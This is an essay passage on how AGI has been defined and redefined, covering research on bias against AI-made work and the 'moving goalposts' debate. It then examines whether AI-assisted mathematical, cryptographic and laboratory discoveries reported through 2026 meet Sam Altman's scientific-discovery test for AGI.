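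Several other experiments test for a double standard by telling people whether a human or an AI made a work of art. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports that people value art less when it carries an AI label, even when they say they can't tell it from human-made art. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, found that this kind of bias is stronger in people who believe only humans are creative. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found a persistent bias against creative writing when readers learned that AI had produced it; in one experiment, 1,440 Americans judged poems by ChatGPT. In *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity*, however, an AI label lowered creativity ratings only for highly useful products, and the drop was larger among people who felt threatened by generative AI.

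These results are good evidence that people judge the same work differently when they think a machine made it. This can be reasonable, since many people care about the experience and effort behind a painting. The results aren't evidence that standards rise over time, because the experiments compared labels at a single moment. The bias might count against Altman's claim, because his visitor from 2020 would have known that ChatGPT was a machine and might have marked it down for that.

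The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* measures changing criteria most directly, using discussions in Reddit's art forums and professional reviews on the site Artnet. After ChatGPT's release, writers in both places gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to criteria that do. Many other things changed in the art world over that period, so the preprint also reports a preregistered experiment. Compared with people who had seen only human work, people who evaluated an AI-made sculpture before judging a human-made one put more weight on qualities that AI is less able to have.

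So exposure to AI can change the criteria people use, at least for sculpture. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AGI, which would record people's definitions, give them a few weeks with a capable model, and then ask for their definitions again.

### Telling a moved goalpost from a better test

Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025, opens with a friend of his making almost the same claim as Altman. The friend thought that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. Béchard agrees that the standard keeps changing, and cites Hofstadter's argument that people devalue whatever machines learn to do to keep humanity special. But he also thinks that our understanding of intelligence has grown, and that may be the better explanation for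 why people changed the tests.

One way to tell a fair revision of the standard for machine intelligence from moving the goalposts is to ask whether the change predicts anything new. *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, takes this idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos and applies it to AI. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding small circles to their model of the heavens to fit what they had already seen, without predicting anything new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory gave it, astronomers worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune there. Similarly, a critic of AI might respond to a machine's success with a new test and a theory of what passing it would take, or might only explain why the success doesn't count. For this reason, gus1365199 considers Chollet's series of ARC puzzles a fair revision, and reserves the charge of moving the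 goalposts for people who only explain why successes don't count.

This is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about whose theories are fruitful. It is easier to check whether anyone put the harder standard on record before a machine met the easier one, and whether anyone had said the easier one would be enough. People who always held the harder standard haven't changed it, but those who accepted the easier one until a machine met it have changed theirs and need to give a reason.

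Turing had proposed open conversation, a harder standard than chess, 47 years before Deep Blue's win. Some people, most clearly Hofstadter, had treated success at chess as sufficient. Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind, because he had predicted that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue was on its way to doing so without it, which supports those who had doubted chess as a test.

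The Turing test is a harder case for the critics. According to Gonçalves, the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a "definition" and a "strong criterion" for the field. Others had rejected it or proposed alternatives long before GPT-4.5 passed a short version in 2025. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" in 1995. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) lists later proposals, including Winograd schemas (2012) and OpenAI's economic standard (2018). Chollet dismissed the test in 2019, so his rejection of it can't have been a response to the 2025 result.

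But many people seem to have respected the Turing test until a machine passed it. Béchard says GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news". Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have claimed that learning and using language takes no intelligence. This is a strong point. The excuse for dismissing success at chess is weaker here, because a program that converses well can usually do many other things. Some loss of interest was still reasonable, because GPT-4.5 passed only when told to adopt a persona. The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore partly true of the Turing test.

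The argument that standards have shifted has less force against people who refused to call ChatGPT AGI in June 2025. OpenAI's charter, Chollet's paper and the easier Metaculus question all set their standards before GPT-3, and ChatGPT had not fully met any of them, so a sceptic could cite any of the three without raising a standard.

A public debate can also appear to shift when nobody in it has changed their mind. People convinced by Deep Blue in 1997 had little reason to keep arguing, while those who had always wanted more continued. Anyone following the debate for thirty years would have heard the demands get steadily harder.

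### Those who think AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers with long careers at Google, argued in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived. They emphasized the word "general". Earlier AI systems each did one job, whereas large language models can discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and take on new tasks from written instructions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 American machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers are far better. On this view, a system can be AGI and still make many mistakes.

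The argument fits one early use of the term. In an essay that gus1365199 quotes, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes that "AGI" was helpful around 2006 because it marked a contrast with programs that only filtered spam or detected card fraud. But she thinks the term has stopped being useful, because the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Voss's definition, for example, required a system to do any cognitive task reliably, and the models of 2023 were not reliable.

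*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that much of this is a choice, and that both loose and strict definitions have drawbacks. A definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet it. One based on abstract puzzles, such as Chollet's, may end up measuring skill at that kind of puzzle.

### The ELIZA effect

Altman assumed that the visitor from 2020 would be a good judge. ELIZA, a chatbot published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, is a reason to doubt this. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own statements into questions. Weizenbaum later wrote that even very short contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Gonçalves calls the ELIZA effect the "conceptual dual" of the AI effect, because it makes people give machines too much credit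 instead of too little.

Weizenbaum may have exaggerated. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse ELIZA, which suggests they were playing along. More recent evidence also counts against the idea that people see minds everywhere. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems. They placed the AIs' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants, and thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

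However, people can overrate a machine's abilities without thinking it has feelings. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) describes an experiment that paid participants for accurately predicting which tasks an AI would get right. They relied heavily on how hard each task would be for a person. The paper's proposed explanation is that people treat success at one task as a sign of an underlying ability that covers the others. This works fairly well for humans, since someone who can solve a hard physics problem can usually follow a simple instruction. But the ChatGPT of 2025 could do difficult mathematics and still make elementary mistakes. A visitor from the past who watched it do the mathematics would probably have assumed it could also do easy tasks, and called it AGI too soon.

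### Companies that lower the bar

Critics have also accused AI companies of lowering the standard for AGI. In December 2024, The Verge published Alex Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, after Altman spoke at *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit. Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". He said the world would go on "in mostly the same way", though things would grow faster. Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's statement nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity".

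Altman was talking about the consequences of AGI, not its definition, but the two are hard to separate. A machine that met the charter's definition would probably change the world a great deal. Altman could answer that businesses take years to adopt new technology. But if an AGI changes little and slow adoption doesn't explain why, it must fall short of the charter's definition.

*AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also draws on Lakatos, but to criticize the people who build and study AGI. It argues that the definition of AGI keeps shifting to match "whatever current systems happen to do". Companies have a motive to do this, since declaring AGI attracts attention and investment.

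The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave OpenAI a different incentive. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites December 2024 reports that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That bar is very high. It is also odd, because profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on what a system can do.

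OpenAI has not lowered the standard in its charter, but Altman's and Brockman's later remarks suggest that its leaders now rely on it less.

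## Scientific discovery as the test: what AI has done by the end of 2026

Under Altman's discovery test, a system counts as AGI if it can discover new science autonomously, or if it is such a good tool that the world's rate of discovery roughly quadruples. By December 2026 there was a strong case that AI had met the first condition, at least in mathematics. The case for the second is much weaker, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the rate of discovery.

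### The forecast for 2026

In the same keynote, Altman bet that in 2026 agents would start to help people discover new knowledge, in limited cases and small ways. A result from that February fits this description well. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger, who had been unimpressed by earlier versions of ChatGPT, tried a more powerful one with his colleagues while studying gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The usual calculations for gluon collisions become unmanageable as the number of particles grows, but for one special arrangement, the AI-assisted work produced a short formula that holds for any number of gluons. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) reports that the formula passed the physicists' checks but applies only to a narrow part of the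 theory.

By May the forecast looked too cautious, because an OpenAI chatbot had settled the "unit distance" conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in mathematics' top journal if people had produced it without AI.

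Altman also made a bolder prediction in the talk, which the press mostly ignored. In the Reuters footage that accompanies The Manila Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says 2026 will mark a breakthrough in AI-driven discovery* (2025), he says that by 2026 a company could use a huge amount of computing on its most important problem, and models would work out things that teams of people couldn't. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026, though for a problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, showed that they sometimes do. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the work took 88 hours.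 Altman's examples were a better chip and work on a disease, which he called "not so far away". AI seems to have produced nothing as dramatic in either field by December 2026.

### What the AI did and what people did

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) that HAWK relies on. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Claude worked on the problem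 together, and one found a way to make the key idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew it. The one researcher who supervised Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

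Anthropic also reports an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, with seven rounds instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still far from practical. Claude at first responded that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher told it that models give up on such problems too easily, suggested the seven-round version, and over the next three days sent three more messages urging it to look for something worth publishing. None of these messages contained a cryptographic idea.

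In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. The result settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which is still open, is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five experts, who held it back while they checked it. In its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to decide whether it proves what its makers announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that its construction was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger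 tests, which the proof passed. The committee also complained that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier work its material rests on. Proper credit matters for fairness, and also for the discovery test, because without it readers can't easily tell which ideas were new.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of their roles. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of suggestions that astonished him.

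Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that several checking programs accepted it and that separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. But nobody can yet follow the argument. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without yet understanding why. By October, human experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *AI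 Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*).

Hardly anyone expected the full result so soon. In July the Metaculus forecast for a proof was still in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, but a proof in 2026 would still have surprised nearly all of them.

### What "autonomously" requires

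People chose the problem in each of these cases. It seems too strict to say that this rules out autonomy, as some critics would. We credit doctoral students with what they find even though they often get their problems from a supervisor, and we credit mathematicians with what they find when working on the Riemann hypothesis even though Riemann posed it.

Still, by the time an open problem is famous, someone has noticed the question, stated it exactly and persuaded others that it matters, which is the hardest part of much of science. AI has shown a little ability to do this. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found another result along the way that nobody had requested. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*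 described the result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers.

The more autonomous work is also not always the greater discovery. That same month, Claude spent eleven days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to Anthropic's technical account, people wrote none of the mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal. But the result was already known, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The Riemann proof was a far greater discovery, but Alpöge did much more to guide it.

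The AES attack is probably the best example of both together. On an ordinary reading of "autonomously", AI had met the first half of Altman's test by July 2026. It did not meet a stricter version, in which the system must also choose the question and verify the answer itself. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

Someone could also object that Altman said "new science", and most people don't count mathematics as science. This objection is harder to answer, because laboratory results are less impressive.

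### Why mathematics came before the laboratory

A computer can check a candidate proof or program at little cost, often as soon as a model produces it. The model can therefore try a huge number of ideas, discard the failures and build on what works. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. If a drug fails in mice, the idea might be bad or the dose might have been wrong.

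Anthropic's two main cryptographic results show how much checking matters even within one field. Researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing it recover a key, but they had to check the argument for the AES attack by hand because running it would take an impossible amount of data.

AI has also made formal checking much faster. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate it into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because Cook compares hours of human labour with elapsed hours and a company can run many agents at once, but the saving is still enormous.

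The 2026 laboratory result that best fits Altman's wording comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery, and used it to study brewer's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system identified questions, proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and interpreted the results with minimal human help. This covers more of the research process than the mathematical results did, because it includes finding the question. But yeast is one of the best-understood organisms, and the findings are far less important than the Riemann hypothesis.

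In chemistry, Molecule.one and Google paired AI with an automated laboratory. In one month the system helped to pick a promising area, then planned the experiments, ran them and analysed the results. Syzov's *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, adds that the work would not have succeeded without people, though the system saved them a great deal of labour. In medicine, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that analyses existing data on questions a scientist sets. Using data on blood proteins, it built a model that predicted survival in patients whose data the researchers had held back.

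Automated laboratories also still need people to maintain them. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night, with students on call when something breaks.

### What it would take to quadruple discovery

Even an AI tool that saved every scientist seven hours in a 45-hour week would fall well short of the second half of the test. Scientists would do in 38 hours what used to take 45. If they spent all the saved time on research, their output would rise by a factor of 45/38, or about 1.2. That would be a remarkable gain from a new tool in a few years, but it is far below a factor of 4.

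A simple formula shows what a fourfold gain would take. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain in output. If AI made half of a scientist's work ten times faster, output would rise about 1.8 times. If AI did that half instantly, output would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. To quadruple output, AI would have to do at least three quarters of the work instantly, or about 83% of it ten times faster. A better chatbot therefore can't quadruple the output of an experimental biologist who spends half the week waiting for cells to grow.

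If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, testing becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that experimental validation is still slow and expensive.

The formula understates AI's contribution because it counts only the hours that AI saves scientists. It misses any gain from choosing better experiments. If AI picked hypotheses that were four times as likely to be right, the same laboratory could make four times as many discoveries without working any faster. The formula also leaves out research that AI does itself. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes did not save any scientist seven hours a week, but they solved a problem that people had failed to solve.

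Leaders of AI companies expect very large gains. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That would be a roughly tenfold increase, much larger than Altman's quadrupling. FutureTech called itself "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the effect.

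### Why nobody can measure the rate of discovery

Measuring whether the world's rate of discovery has quadrupled would require counting discoveries, and they don't come in equal units. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, so when Alpöge and Claude proved it, those theorems became unconditional. That proof could be counted as one discovery or as hundreds.

Counting papers is an easy but misleading way to measure discovery, and AI makes it more misleading because it can help people write papers without finding out anything new. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that narrow measures of productivity and the pressure to publish already reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive to researchers whether or not it improves their understanding. They cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Citations are a better sign of importance,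 but they take years to accumulate.

The pace of discovery is easier to measure within a single field. The Clay Mathematics Institute named its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one of them in the next 26 years. Between September and November 2026, AI and the people working with it solved two more and half of another. By that measure, the pace has risen far more than fourfold. But AI companies had more reason to work on these problems than on any others, since a solution brings enormous publicity. Altman's condition also covers all of the world's research, and mathematics is a small part of that.

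### Two other discovery tests

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Physicists could recognize the right answer at once. The system would have to invent a new way of thinking about space and time, and no proof checker could guide it to one.

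The test would be hard to run properly. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and a few later documents in the training data could reveal the answer. The people running the test would also know which theory they wanted, and could easily steer the system toward it with their questions. The test is also a very demanding standard for AGI. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed it, so a system might fail it and still match most people at most things.

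Altman discussed another test with David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, at an award ceremony in Berlin in September 2025. Deutsch doubted that language models were on the way to general intelligence. Altman asked whether he would change his mind if a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch said he would, and Altman accepted this as a test.

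This is much harder than the test Altman set at Snowflake three months earlier, since the system must choose the problem and explain its reasons. The Riemann proof would fall short on both counts, because Alpöge helped to choose the route and nobody can yet follow the full argument. A test based on quantum gravity also lacks the main advantage of Hassabis's test, because the effects of quantum gravity are so hard to observe that physicists might argue for decades about whether GPT-8 was right.

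### Does discovery show general intelligence?

A system can make discoveries in one field and be useless in every other. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any person but does nothing else. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few hands go up. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% say yes, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. Scientists seem to value someone who can help with whatever task comes up.

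This objection is right about the wording of Altman's test. If a hundred narrow programs like AlphaFold together quadrupled the rate of discovery, none of them would be AGI by Voss's definition, because each could do only one job. Altman said that passing the test would satisfy any standard he could imagine, but these programs would pass it without meeting the standard Voss had already set.

The objection is weaker against the systems that made the discoveries of 2026. Anthropic did not build Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, and the model also finds flaws in ordinary software. To get its result on HAWK, it had to read papers, write programs, plan experiments and criticize its own ideas. These are general skills, but they are mostly skills of reading, reasoning and coding, used on problems with a clear test of success. A model can be very good at those and still handle a difficult client badly,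 or fail to notice that a colleague has misunderstood the plan.
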